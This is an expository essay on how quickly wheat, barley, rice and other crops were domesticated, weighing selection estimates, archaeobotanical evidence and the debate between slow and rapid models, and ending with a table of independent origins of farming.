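In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication revealed by an expanding archaeological record*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) made a wider comparison of 18 traits in 15 kinds of crop. They concluded that cereals took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years to become non-shattering. Their estimates of the selection coefficient *s* ranged from 0.0007 for emmer to about 0.1 for einkorn and barley. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with that duration, because at 0.1 a crop goes from 10 to 90 percent non-shattering in under 50 years.

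The high value of 0.1 may come from an error. Fuller and colleagues derived their values of *s* from rates of change in haldanes, or standard deviations of a trait per generation. In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) report that the formula behind the earlier haldanes was wrong. They give corrected rates but do not recalculate *s*, so the safest course is to set aside the value of 0.1 and rely on the dated shares.

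Allaby and colleagues provide the most detailed set of these, and they allow the strength of selection to change over time, as it surely did. The table shows their results for each crop.

| Crop | Non-shattering share of the remains | Estimated *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Barley | Almost none before 9500 BCE; up to 30% at a few sites between 9000 and 8500; 100% at some sites after 7400 | Below 0.002 early in the ninth millennium BCE, above 0.003 late in it; above 0.005 in the northern Levant |
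| Emmer | About 26% in the southern Levant up to 8300 BCE | About 0.001 around 8000 BCE; perhaps above 0.004 in the seventh millennium |
| Einkorn | About 22% at Tell Qaramel in Syria, perhaps before 10,000 BCE; none at two later sites | About 0.001 until 8250 BCE; about 0.003 after 8000 |
| Rice, lower Yangtze | Under 15% around 5700 BCE; 47% a thousand years later, when people lived at Tianluoshan | About 0.001 before 5500 BCE; just over 0.003 between 5000 and 4500 |

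The wheat figures rest on small samples, 672 fragments of emmer and 504 of einkorn. Non-shattering einkorn ears are far more common at Tell Qaramel than at Jerf el Ahmar and Dja'de, two later sites where other evidence points to cultivation. This is the reverse of the change expected during domestication. Allaby and colleagues excluded the two later sites because they judged that these probably lay off the main path to domestication. They also warn that the date for Tell Qaramel may be up to a thousand years too early.

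No known site was occupied for the whole of the change, so they had to link sites into chains, assuming that each younger crop descended from an older one. For every pair of sites, they simulated the generations in between and found the *s* that would turn the older site's share into the younger site's. They then gave the best scores to links that needed little selection and only slow movement of people between sites. This is a reasonable way to choose among possible histories, but it favours low values of *s*. A chain with a late, fast change would score worse than one with an early, slow change, even if the fast change was the one that happened.

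A rougher check on barley does not use the chains. If 30 percent of the ears were non-shattering in about 8750 BCE and 99 percent in 7400 BCE, the logarithm of the odds rose by 5.4 in 1,350 years, which gives an *s* of 0.004. The few early sites with 30 percent may have been ahead of the rest, but starting from 5 percent raises *s* only to 0.0056. An *s* of 0.05 would have completed either change in 110 to 160 years. The region as a whole therefore changed slowly, whether or not the chains are right, although a single village could have changed faster.

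### How far back the slow change might go

Weak selection also implies an early start. At an *s* of 0.001, the domesticated form of emmer needs about 10,500 years to rise from one plant in 100,000 to 26 percent. If it reached 26 percent by 8300 BCE, the rise began near 18,800 BCE, in the last ice age. Allaby and colleagues get a similar average date for barley in the southern Levant, about 20,000 BCE, but about 10,500 BCE for the northern Levant.

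They suggest that gathering from wild stands might have exerted a slight pressure on the plants 22,000 years ago, but they do not claim that people were farming then, and they describe any account of the cause as speculation. They note that other researchers have reported early cultivation at Ohalo II, an ice-age camp beside the Sea of Galilee, but they think that cultivation was probably a dead end. *A re-evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* repeats the finding of an early start for Near Eastern cereals, with selection likely beginning more than ten thousand years before the first domesticated forms.

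The early dates are much less secure than the shares of non-shattering ears, because they depend on an assumed starting frequency and on selection staying constant through millennia from which almost no ears survive. If one wild emmer plant in a hundred was already non-shattering, the same rise to 26 percent takes about 3,550 years, and the start moves from 18,800 to 11,850 BCE. Allaby and colleagues acknowledge that such weak selection also needs large plant populations, since chance would outweigh it in a small one.

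Genetic work offers some independent support. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication*, a 2025 study, estimates that the lineage leading to domesticated barley began to separate from its wild relatives about 25,000 years ago. But wild populations drift apart for many reasons, including changes in climate, so this date doesn't tell us when human influence began. There is better evidence that barley at some sites went from almost entirely shattering to entirely non-shattering over about 2,000 years, between 9500 and 7400 BCE.

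### Why selection may have been weak

Harvesting habits are the simplest explanation. Farmers had good reason to cut early to save grain, and early cutting removes most of the advantage of a non-shattering ear. If only 0.3 percent of the wild grain had fallen by harvest time, *s* would be about 0.003, even with perfect resowing. Gathering fallen spikelets from the ground would favour the wild type outright.

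The history of sickles partly fits this explanation. Allaby and colleagues find that selection in the northern Levant strengthened sharply around 8000 BCE, about when new types of sickle spread there. They find no such increase in the southern Levant and infer that people in the two regions harvested differently. The timing in the north suggests that the new sickles strengthened selection, but people may instead have adopted them because their crops had become easier to cut and carry home whole.

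Seed from wild stands could have slowed the change even where harvesting favoured non-shattering plants strongly. A family whose crop had failed, or whose store had run low, might top up its seed from the hills, where almost every plant shattered. Suppose the village takes a share *m* of its seed from wild stands every year. The non-shattering share then stops rising when it reaches

p = 1 − m(1 + s) / s

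With an *s* of 0.05 and an *m* of 2 percent, the crop settles at 58 percent non-shattering and stays there as long as the habit lasts. With an *m* of 5 percent, the trait cannot spread. An archaeologist who measured 58 percent at several dates would infer no selection, although non-shattering plants had a 5 percent advantage in the field every year. The published coefficients therefore measure the net effect of selection and whatever counteracted it.

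Allaby and colleagues describe a partly non-shattering crop of this kind as one possible stable state, which fallow years, changing harvest methods and restocking could all have maintained. Bower reports that Tanno and Willcox likewise suspect some farmers kept tending and harvesting wild wheat while others grew the domesticated form.

Cyprus provides something like a natural experiment for the restocking idea, because early settlers carried einkorn there, away from the wild stands of the mainland. Fuller and colleagues (2014) cite evidence that einkorn's grain size increased about ten times as fast on the island as on the mainland, and suggest isolation from the wild population as a possible cause. They also mention a bottleneck, the loss of genetic variety when a crop descends from a small amount of seed. The comparison supports the restocking idea only indirectly, because it concerns grain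 size rather than shattering.

A third proposal is that selection on each gene was weak because people were changing many genes at once. A new version of a gene spreads by selection because plants without it leave fewer offspring. If 40 genes each carried an advantage of 0.05, a plant with all the new versions would have to leave about seven times as many descendants as a plant with none. With an *s* of 0.003 for each gene, it would need to leave only 13 percent more. Allaby and colleagues report that their low values match what this constraint predicts if domestication affected dozens of genes. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* makes a related argument based on the burden that such replacements place on a population. However, the constraint limits only the total selection across all genes, so farmers could have selected strongly for whole ears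 and hardly at all for most other traits.

Interactions between genes may also have hidden the trait. *Genetic study tackles mystery of slow plant domestications*, a notice from Washington University in St. Louis, points out that domestication traits often have a simple genetic basis and so should spread quickly, yet archaeologists find that they spread slowly. One possible explanation is epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another. Emmer, for example, descends from a cross between two wild grasses and carries a full set of chromosomes from each. If the shattering genes in one set are faulty, those in the other still work, so the plant scatters at least some of its seed. If each fault occurs in one plant in 100,000 and the two combine at random, only one plant in ten billion has both.

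Masking of this kind could have long delayed emmer's domestication. It cannot be the general explanation, because einkorn and barley have only one set of these genes and still took millennia to domesticate. For them, early harvesting and the use of wild seed are more plausible explanations. Both would have depended on local custom, which may be why the estimates of *s* differ so much between the northern and southern Levant.

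### Grain size, and the quicker case of rye

Domesticated cereals also have larger grains than wild ones, and this trait appears to have evolved before non-shattering ears. In *Contrasting patterns in crop domestication and domestication rates* (2007), Dorian Fuller argued that grains grew larger first, perhaps within the first 500 to 1,000 years of cultivation, and that non-shattering became fixed 1,000 to 2,000 years later. This order gave him a reason to doubt that sickles drove domestication, because harvesting with sickles directly favours plants whose ears stay whole. The Jordan study also places larger grains first, reporting them from many PPNA sites, whereas non-shattering ears became dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between about 7500 and 6300 BCE.

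Estimates of how fast these traits evolved have changed more than estimates of the order in which they appeared. In 2014, Fuller and colleagues found that non-shattering often evolved 10 to 100 times faster than grain size. Their corrected rates from 2025 support this only for rice, and the difference there is only sevenfold. In einkorn the two traits changed at the same rate, 0.0012 haldanes. In barley, grain breadth changed faster than non-shattering, at 0.0011 haldanes compared with 0.0006. They date the increase in barley grain size to between 9500 and 6950 BCE, and the loss of shattering to between 9080 and 6200 BCE, so the two changes overlapped for most of their duration. This agrees with *Long and attenuated* (Fuller, 2017), which described both changes as gradual, taking 2,000 to 4,000 years.

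Grains could get larger while ears still shattered because the two traits responded to different pressures. Botanists long supposed that seeds became larger because people buried them deeper than they would naturally lie, and only large seeds had the reserves to reach the surface. Jones, Kluyver and colleagues tested this idea on eight pulse crops and their wild relatives in *The Origins of Agriculture*. Larger seeds emerged better from depth in five of the crops, but domesticated plants differed from wild ones in only two, so the researchers judged deep burial an unlikely general cause of larger seeds.

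Jones and colleagues also looked at vegetables grown for their leaves, stems or roots. These too have larger seeds than their wild ancestors, although nobody eats the seeds. They therefore favour competition between seedlings in crowded plots as part of the cause. A large seed gives a young plant a head start over its neighbours, so seeds can become larger even if nobody selects them for size. On this account, larger grain is a sign that people were sowing dense plots, even where the ears still shattered.

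Rye changed faster than wheat and barley. It spread into Europe from Anatolia as a weed in fields of those two cereals, and farmers later began growing it as a crop because it does well in cool weather. Fuller and colleagues (2025) compiled grain measurements from across Europe and found that the average breadth rose by about 29 percent during the first millennium BCE. They estimate that the change took 500 to 1,000 years, at a rate of 0.0022 to 0.0065 haldanes, which is about two to six times the rate for grain size in wheat and barley. They think that experienced farmers may have chosen the larger grains on purpose.

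The lower rate is safer because it rests on 133 grains and the higher one on only 30. Fuller and colleagues also give inconsistent lengths for the shorter episode, with 550 years in their text but about 800 years (1255 to 450 BCE) in their table. They measured the grain and not the joints of the ear, so the rye figures don't show how quickly it stopped shattering. Rye had also been growing, ripening and being harvested with other cereals for thousands of years before its grains began to widen. Some of its domestication may have happened while it was still a weed, in which case the later episode would be shorter than the whole process.

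People in Syria had begun to domesticate an earlier rye during the Pre-Pottery Neolithic. Its grains grew about 13 percent broader over some 700 years, and a few non-shattering ears appeared at Abu Hureyra on the Euphrates. The crop never became common in the region, and farmers there very probably gave it up before the period ended.

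## Could domestication have been quick after all?

Ears from excavated villages show that domesticated cereals took a long time to replace wild ones, but they don't show when people began to cultivate wild plants. Every estimate of how long domestication took depends on that starting date. Barley from some sites was entirely non-shattering after 7400 BCE. If people in the Levant first sowed cereals around 9500 BCE, domestication took about 2,100 years by that measure. If they began only shortly before cereals of domesticated form appeared in the northern Levant, around 8250 BCE, it took roughly half as long. Claims of cultivation at two older camps, if correct, would lengthen it to about 3,600 or 13,600 years.

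Peleg and colleagues describe the debate as one between two models. In the first, domestication was unintentional, took millennia and happened in several places. In the second, which they favour, people who knew wild plants well chose the crops deliberately and domesticated them quickly in a single "core area", which supporters place in south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria. Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher, two members of Peleg's team, have argued for quick domestication alongside the botanist Simcha Lev-Yadun and the geneticist Manfred Heun. Dorian Fuller, Robin Allaby and the archaeobotanist George Willcox are among those who argue for slow change.

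### How to recognise the cultivation of wild plants

Archaeologists have inferred pre-domestication cultivation at more than a dozen sites across the Fertile Crescent. Since the cereal ears look wild, they rely on other signs, mainly larger grains, seeds of field weeds, a decline in gathered wild species, and stored grain.

Storage is the weakest of these. A store shows that people harvested more than they could eat at once, which foragers can also do. Weide, Riehl and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*, mention stored grains of wild grasses from Gilgal, a PPNA site in the Jordan Valley, and from the early levels of Çatalhöyük in Turkey. Many of the wild grasses that people ate in this period were never domesticated. Storage matters more because it made yearly resowing possible.

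A decline in gathered foods is a little more informative. People who sow cereals have less need of other wild seeds, and in the Levant wild cereals did gradually replace other wild grasses from the end of the last ice age. But foragers would also make this switch if a better climate gave them denser stands of wild wheat. Seed counts can also be misleading, because a few figs may leave more seeds than a season's bread. Several PPNA sites in the southern Levant produced so many fig seeds and pistachio shells that every other plant looks scarce.

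Farther east, at Chogha Golan in the Zagros foothills of western Iran, the same sign points to a different history. People there gathered wild grasses for almost 2,000 years before domesticated emmer replaced them as the main plant food in about 7850 BCE. Weide and colleagues conclude that the usual idea of pre-domestication cultivation does not fit this site.

Weeds once seemed the best sign of cultivation, because some plants thrive in tilled soil and are rare elsewhere. But many of them are edible, so their seeds may be the remains of meals. Weide, Hodgson and colleagues (2021), in *The association of arable weeds with modern wild cereal habitats*, point out that plants archaeologists treat as field weeds also grow among wild cereals today. Abbo, Lev-Yadun and Gopher (2021), in *Harvest techniques*, add that the harvesting method affects which weeds are gathered with the cereals. Someone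 who pulls up cereals by hand can leave the weeds standing, while someone with a sickle cuts whatever is in the way.

### A test for tillage

Alexander Weide, an archaeobotanist at Oxford, and colleagues therefore asked what kind of ground the weeds had grown in, rather than whether weeds were present. Tilling kills many plants in the middle of the growing season. Species that flower over many months can germinate again and still set seed, so they do better in tilled fields than species with a short flowering period. Perennials that regrow from broken pieces of root have a similar advantage.

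*A new functional ecological model reveals the nature of early plant management* (2022) compares the plants in wild cereal stands in Israel, from the northern Negev to Galilee, with those in tilled fields. It uses the differences to build a formula that scores a sample of seeds by how disturbed the soil was where the plants grew. The paper applies this formula to seeds from some of the oldest villages in what are now Palestine and Syria, and finds that soil disturbance at the key sites was similar to that in untilled wild stands.

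The University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic*, a summary for general readers, concludes that villagers harvested their cereals from grasslands, not fields, and that such grasslands would have supported them for more than 1,000 years. The test can't support a claim that strong, because the formula detects tillage and would give the same score to a family that scattered seed on unbroken ground as to one that sowed nothing. The paper it summarizes describes low-input practices suited to how large-seeded grasses grow, which could include some sowing.

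### Large grains on wild ears

*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, a 2026 study, applied the same test and also measured grain size. The archaeobotanist Jade Whitlam and her colleagues worked on Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two early settlements 25 kilometres apart in the Wadi el-Hasa in southern Jordan. People lived at el-Hemmeh in two separate periods, which lets researchers compare barley from the same valley before and after domestication.

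The team measured 228 barley grains and analysed the carbon in 143 grains of barley and wheat. Plants take in less carbon-13, a heavy, stable form, than ordinary carbon-12. A plant short of water closes its leaf pores and discriminates less between the two, so a lower discrimination score means the plant had less water. In modern barley, a score above 18 parts per thousand indicates plenty of water, and one below 17 indicates water stress. The table gives the averages for barley.

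| Settlement | Approximate dates (BCE) | Ears | Grain breadth × thickness (mm) | Carbon discrimination (parts per thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharara | 9250–9200 | Wild | 1.91 × 1.25 | 17.0 |
| El-Hemmeh, earlier village | 9400–8700 | Wild | 2.40 × 1.64 | 15.9 |
| El-Hemmeh, later village | 7500–7000 | Domesticated | 2.47 × 1.77 | 16.8 |

Judging by its ears, the barley at the earlier village at el-Hemmeh was wild, but its average grain was already between the usual wild and domesticated sizes, and some grains were as large as domesticated ones. By the time of the later village, the ears had become domesticated, but the average grain was only 3 percent broader. An archaeologist who had only the grains could easily have dated the change to the wrong millennium.

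Water explains part of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh, where larger barley grains tended to have higher carbon scores and so had probably grown in damper places or wetter years. The relationship is real but weak, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. At Sharara the pattern pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Water cannot explain why Sharara's grains were smaller than el-Hemmeh's, because Sharara's barley grew in wetter conditions. Whitlam and colleagues suggest that Sharara had a local type of wild barley, adapted to dry country, with an inherited tendency to small grains.

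The weed test gave the same result as in the earlier study. Eight of the nine usable samples, two from Sharara and seven from the earlier village at el-Hemmeh, indicated little disturbance of the soil. The other fell in the range where tilled and untilled ground overlap, and was probably a mixture of plants from several sources. Deep burial by tillage therefore cannot explain the large grains here. Experiments on wheat have also given that explanation little support. *Genetic evidence for differential selection of grain and embryo weight* cites a test in which wild and domesticated seedlings emerged about equally well from depths of up to seven centimetres.

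Whitlam and colleagues want to redefine pre-domestication cultivation accordingly. They suggest that instead of digging and sowing fields each year, people may have kept grazing animals off wild stands, resown the stands occasionally, and harvested from both wet and dry ground. They also hypothesize that better growing conditions first made grains larger without any genetic change, people then put more effort into cereals, non-shattering ears spread, and only after that did selection produce inherited increases in grain size. No sample from the later village was good enough for the weed test, so nobody yet knows when annual tillage began in the valley. Nine samples from two settlements are also a small basis for redefining a practice across the Fertile Crescent.

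If PPNA villagers did not sow every year, the weak selection that Allaby's group measured is much easier to understand, because a stand that reseeds itself from fallen grain grows almost entirely from the seed of plants that shatter. But the lack of annual sowing would also undermine the long timetable, since the centuries before annual sowing would count as gathering or light management rather than as part of the time that farming took to change the crop.

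### Ohalo II and Abu Hureyra

The earliest claimed cultivation was at the ice-age camp of Ohalo II. Soon after people left its brush huts, the Sea of Galilee rose and sealed the site under mud, which preserved it extraordinarily well. *Composite Sickles and Cereal Harvesting Methods at 23,000-Years-Old Ohalo II, Israel* reports more than 50 radiocarbon dates for the site, and most of those from the excavated features fall between 23,500 and 22,500 years ago.

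Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, examined about 150,000 seeds and fruits from the camp and argued that its occupants had tried growing cereals on a small scale. About a tenth of the seeds came from thirteen kinds of plant that are now weeds, and three-quarters of these weed seeds were corn cleavers. Flint blades carried the polish that comes from cutting cereals before they are fully ripe. The rough scars of the domesticated form appeared on 36 percent of 320 barley ear fragments and 25 percent of 148 wheat fragments. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 10 percent indicates domestication. Snir and colleagues do not claim the plants were domesticated, but they think cultivation is the most likely reason for so many rough scars.

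Most of this evidence fits gathering as well. Corn cleavers could have come in with wild barley, a possibility Snir and colleagues consider. The camp also held nearly three times as many grains of other grasses as of cereals, which suggests that its people gathered widely. The rough scars on the wheat are harder to explain by gathering, but Peleg and colleagues have shown that some wild emmer ears shatter only in their upper half, which would leave such scars without any cultivation. Snir and colleagues had tried to rule out the lower parts of ears by measuring fragment width, but Peleg's team doubts that such measurements reliably separate wild from domesticated wheat.

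People may have caused the ripped scars on barley by tearing the ears apart while they were green. An earlier study explained the ripped scars at el-Hemmeh this way. Snir and colleagues reply that, in field trials, green ears left to dry still came apart with clean scars. So the explanation works only if people at Ohalo II processed the ears before they dried.

Even if the claim is right, Ohalo II can't be treated as the start of domestication. Snir and colleagues found no sign that the practice continued, though they acknowledge that there is little plant evidence from the period immediately afterwards. They add that so many rough scars after a short trial might point to fast domestication. The site therefore supports a quick process that failed as much as a slow one that lasted.

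Abu Hureyra is a more serious candidate because it is only about 13,000 years old. In *New evidence of Late Glacial cereal cultivation* (2001), Hillman, Hedges and colleagues argued that hunter-gatherers there began to grow crops when the climate suddenly turned cold and dry. Wild plants that had been staple foods for at least four centuries declined steeply, and the team argued that people started sowing to replace them. They also held that Neolithic farming grew out of this early cultivation.

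They thought so because seeds of supposed field weeds became common, some food plants seemed to be growing outside their natural range, wear on the sickle blades changed, and some grains became larger. Peleg and colleagues think all four reasons have serious problems, and the later work on weeds and grain size gives independent grounds for doubting those two.

Colledge and Conolly (2010), in *Reassessing the evidence for the cultivation of wild crops*, reanalysed the plant remains from the three phases involved, which date from about 13,100 to 12,000 years ago. They agree that the climate changed and that woodland retreated from the site, taking with it the habitats of many large-seeded plants. But they argue that people made up the loss by gathering a wider range of less rewarding plants. The supposed weeds would then have been food, and the remains can be explained without cultivation.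 This explanation requires fewer assumptions, and it carries extra weight because Sue Colledge was one of the researchers who made the original claim. If she and Conolly are right, the process began about 1,500 years later.

### The case for a quick and deliberate change

Abbo and his colleagues begin with the fact that wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so someone who saved seed from a single unusual plant would soon have a nearly pure crop of its type, however rare that type had been. Suppose a family started with 20 non-shattering spikelets, and each spikelet sown yielded between 2.5 and 7.2 new ones, the range that Willcox (2024) reports from experimental plots of wild einkorn. If they ate none of the crop, they would have more than 100,000 spikelets after five to ten harvests.

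The family would first have to notice the plant, and fully non-shattering wheat is almost never seen in the wild. Peleg and colleagues searched stands of wild emmer in Israel for 20 years and found none. They did find ears that shatter only in their upper half, which occur when only one of emmer's two sets of shattering genes is faulty. Such ears still held two to five spikelets more than two months after ripening, and the team saw large stands of them on Mount Gilboa after a heatwave in April 2021. A forager could have spotted such a plant and chosen it, and a second fault in the cultivated crop would have made it fully non-shattering. Heun and Andrea Brandolini describe a parallel in einkorn around Karacadağ in south-eastern Turkey, where wild stands contain patches of partly shattering plants.

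Easier threshing could have given farmers a motive to domesticate wheat quickly. Fuller and colleagues argued in 2010 that farmers would have avoided domesticated ears because having to break them apart by hand created a "labour trap". But *Threshing efficiency as an incentive for rapid domestication of emmer wheat* (2013) tested this and found that non-shattering wheat with husked grain took about 30 percent less time to thresh than wild wheat. Later types whose grain falls free of the husk cut the remaining time by about 85 percent.

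The experiment is a good answer to the labour trap but a weaker explanation of how selection began. When only one plant in a hundred is non-shattering, a 30 percent saving on that plant shortens the whole job by 0.3 percent, which nobody would notice. The saving matters once a family has a separate batch of the new type, which requires somebody to have already picked it out.

Peleg and colleagues rely mainly on peas, lentils and other pulses. Most wild pulse seeds are dormant and do not sprout in the year they are sown, so a farmer loses much of the seed and harvests little. Peleg and colleagues cite experiments showing that cultivation is not worthwhile until a plant without dormancy turns up. If so, people must have found the mutant before they began cultivating, with no long period of growing wild plants. They also argue that if pulses changed quickly, there is no reason to think that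 the cereals grown beside them changed slowly. The argument about pulses is persuasive, though hard to check at an excavation because archaeologists cannot tell from a burnt seed whether it was dormant. The extension to cereals is unconvincing because wild cereals are worth sowing, so people did not have to wait for a mutant before growing them.

Another objection concerns the slow curves. If one ear can carry both kinds of scar, the share of rough scars may vary with the weather and the harvest date even when the plants stay the same. A field of half-shattering emmer would leave about equal numbers of each if it were cut early, but mostly rough scars if it were cut late, because the upper spikelets would already have fallen.

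The barley remains in a village may also be a mix of wild and farmed grain. Suppose that in 8750 BCE a village took 70 percent of its barley from wild hillsides and the rest from fields that were already fully domesticated. About 30 percent of the ears in its rubbish would be non-shattering. If its people gathered a little less wild barley in each generation, an excavator would find a smooth rise in the non-shattering share over a thousand years and might take it for slow evolution, although the crop had not changed.

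### Replies from the other side

Fuller, Willcox and Allaby (2012), in *Early agricultural pathways*, concluded that the genetic and archaeological evidence increasingly favoured a patchwork of slower changes over a single rapid origin in a core area. Much of their case concerns where the crops came from, but it also draws on the slow rise of non-shattering ears in several crops.

The problem of two scars on one ear mainly affects emmer. Barley has only one set of the shattering genes, yet its non-shattering share also rose over more than a thousand years. Peleg and colleagues point to barley crosses that produce partly brittle ears, but these would have to have been very common to explain the whole trend. Rice is an even better comparison, because its non-shattering share also rose slowly, in a part of China unconnected to the Levant or its wheat.

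The mixing of wild and farmed harvests could explain the mixed remains of any crop, and Willcox accepts it as one possible cause. But if domestication was rapid and mixing explains the barley remains, some fields must have held fully domesticated barley by about 9000 BCE, and villagers must have kept gathering wild barley on a large scale for more than a thousand years afterward. The change in what people ate would still have been slow.

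Willcox thinks deliberate selection very unlikely. Farmers without modern breeding methods choose the plants they like and sow their seed together, which works only if the trait is visible, inherited and wanted. Non-shattering ears are hard to spot because people usually cut the crop before it sheds, and late-ripening wild ears look just as whole. He also thinks people who had never harvested a non-shattering field would have had no reason to want the trait, because they would not have known how useful it was. Peleg's half-shattering ears partly answer the objection about visibility, but they do not show that a forager who saw one would expect its seed to produce more of the same.

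Yet Willcox's own experiments are some of the best evidence that change could be fast. He grew wild einkorn in southern France for 19 years and cut some plots with flint sickles while the ears were half green. Between 5 and 20 percent of the crop fell before or during the harvest. If farmers sowed only what they had cut, on clean ground, losses of that size would give a selection coefficient of 0.05 to 0.25, and non-shattering plants would go from one in 100,000 to 99 percent of the crop in about 70 to 310 years. A few non-shattering plants accidentally got into one field and became dominant in less than ten years, though they may have had other advantages.

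Two further results show how people could have avoided this. About 80 percent of the einkorn that Willcox cut completely green still germinated, so villagers could have harvested before any grain fell and kept good seed, with almost no selection. When he left the plots unsown after the first year, the second crop was generally too thin to be worth harvesting, so anyone who cut that thoroughly had to sow every year. Villagers who relied on untilled grassland must have cut less thoroughly, moved between stands, or scattered some seed. Willcox warns that the trials should be repeated in the plants' native hills before anyone relies heavily on them.

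The economist Serge Svizzero separates how quick domestication was from whether it was deliberate, two questions that both camps tend to join. His *Plant domestication more rapid under optimizing behavior* (2018) models early cultivators who want the largest yield for the least work. They cut the standing ears and also gather the fallen grain, so the harvest itself favours neither shattering nor non-shattering plants. But they process the two batches separately, which selects for non-shattering plants. Domestication is therefore quick but unintended. The model has not been tested against archaeological evidence, but it shows that speed alone would not prove a deliberate plan.

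### What would settle it

The two sides agree on more than their models suggest. Peleg and colleagues accept that a non-shattering ear is strong evidence of domestication, and object only to using the changing proportion of such ears to measure how long domestication took. Willcox accepts that non-shattering plants can take over quickly under annual sowing. Neither side disputes that people ate wild wheat and barley at Ohalo II more than ten thousand years before anyone farmed.

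A major obstacle to measuring the speed of domestication is that researchers must join short records from different places. Riehl, Asouti and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, raise this problem in their account of Chogha Golan, where eight metres of deposits cover more than 2,000 years. They infer that when wild foods became less reliable after about 8250 BCE, people there responded by cultivating barley more intensively. Domesticated emmer appeared roughly 200 years later.

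That looks quick, but a domesticated crop brought in from another valley would leave the same pattern. The evidence from Çayönü in south-eastern Turkey is similarly ambiguous. *Genetic variation and genetic control of intraspikelet differences in grain weight* describes slender, wild-type emmer grains in the lowest layers that contained emmer, and only plump, domesticated-type grains in the upper half of an occupation lasting about 500 years. Feldman and Kislev, in *Domestication of emmer wheat and evolution of free-threshing tetraploid wheat*, give an intermediate figure for the southern Levant, dating domesticated emmer to several hundred years after people first cultivated the wild plant.

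Burnt grain stores with their chaff would be a better test than village rubbish, because a store usually holds only one or two harvests. If domestication was rapid, nearly every early barley store should be almost wholly wild or almost wholly domesticated. In a long-lived village with wild ancestors growing nearby, the stores should also change from wild to domesticated within a century or two. If domestication was slow, stores should contain a mix of the two types, with the domesticated share rising from layer to layer over many centuries in the same village.

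Weed samples from between 8500 and 7500 BCE would help date the start of annual tillage. If tillage began around 8500, the rapid side would be right about the pace if ears in the same fields became non-shattering within two or three centuries, and wrong if they took another thousand years. Proving that the change was intentional would be much harder, since a family that simply resowed its late-cut harvest every year could have produced the same ears in about the same time.

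## Did farming begin once or in many places?

People outside Southwest Asia farmed different plants. When Europeans reached the Americas, they met farmers who grew maize, potatoes and manioc and had no wheat or barley. People in the New Guinea highlands had developed farming based on bananas, taro and yams. Researchers agree that farming began several times, but their counts range from seven to more than 20, and some of these beginnings were thousands of years apart. This makes the transition harder to call abrupt than if farming had begun only once.

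### How to recognise an independent origin

An origin of farming is independent if people domesticated a local plant without first getting crops, or the idea of growing them, from farmers elsewhere. Archaeologists look for a wild ancestor that grew in the region and a sequence of local finds that trace the shift from gathering the wild plant to growing a domesticated form. They also check that the earliest layers of that sequence contain no foreign crops.

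Farming clearly began independently in the Americas, because farmers there had no contact with Eurasian farmers before their own crops appeared. It also began independently in China, where people were growing millet and rice long before wheat arrived in the third millennium BCE.

South Asia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, are harder to judge. Fuller and colleagues (2014) describe herders who moved into the western Sahel with domesticated animals and only later began to grow pearl millet. In peninsular India, too, people herded and hunted before they had crops or settled villages. Sheep and goats were first domesticated in Southwest Asia, so herders who kept them had at least a distant link to people who already produced food. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, call domestication "primary" when it was truly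 independent and "secondary" when outside influence inspired it. They concede that the evidence often does not separate the two.

Living crops can mislead as well. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov named eight centres of origin in 1926. According to *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture*, he looked for regions where a crop had many varieties, wild ancestors and a long history. But a crop that crosses with wild relatives as it spreads picks up local genes and can look native. Barley in Central Asia resembles the wild barley there, which led some geneticists to propose a second centre of domestication east of the Zagros Mountains. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* attributes the resemblance to crossing between local wild plants and a crop that had already arrived from the west.

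Much of the disagreement over the number of origins comes from different counting rules. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* lists eight areas, but two of them, the Middle East and the Fertile Crescent, overlap, which leaves seven. It treats China as a single area and omits South Asia. Larson and colleagues count at least 11 regions and mention several more candidates, while Fuller and colleagues think there were perhaps more than 20.

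The longer lists use a looser test. Larson and colleagues map every region where people probably domesticated at least one plant or animal, including some where the only evidence is a domesticated form found far from its wild ancestor's home. Sorghum's ancestor is African, but the oldest domesticated sorghum that Fuller and colleagues could cite in 2014 came from India. They also report that barnyard millet grains in northern Japan grew about 20 percent larger over 2,000 to 3,000 years, a case of people changing a plant without living from it. The long lists are therefore a good guide to how readily people took up cultivation, while the shorter ones come closer to counting the places where crops went on to feed most of the population.

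### Nine regions and their dates

The table lists nine regions with good claims to having started farming independently. The dates for Southwest Asia come from Borrell and colleagues. The Chinese dates combine several studies, some of which conflict. The other dates come from Fuller and colleagues (2014), converted here to BCE, and later finds may have changed some of them. Most of the crops come from Larson and colleagues' list.

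| Region | First cultivation (BCE) | First domesticated forms (BCE) | Main crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | About 9500 (disputed) | 8250–8050 | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas |
| Yangtze valley | About 11,000, or 8000–6000 | About 9000 from leaves; change in the ear complete about 4000 | Rice |
| Northern China | Perhaps 9000; clear by 6000 | 6000–5500, perhaps under way by 9000 | Broomcorn and foxtail millet |
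| New Guinea | 5000–4400 | No clear date | Banana, taro, yams |
| Mesoamerica | By about 8000 | Squash 8000–6000; maize by 6700 | Maize, squash, beans |
| Andes, Amazonia and nearby lowlands | By about 9000 | Squash in Ecuador by 9000; tubers cultivated by 5000 | Manioc, potato, sweet potato, quinoa |
| Eastern North America | About 3000 | 2500–2000 | Sunflower, squash, goosefoot |
| West Africa and the Sahel | 4000–3000 (inferred) | Pearl millet by 2000 | Pearl millet, cowpea, African rice |
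| South Asia | No clear date | Some millets before 2500 | Small millets, mung bean, pigeon pea |

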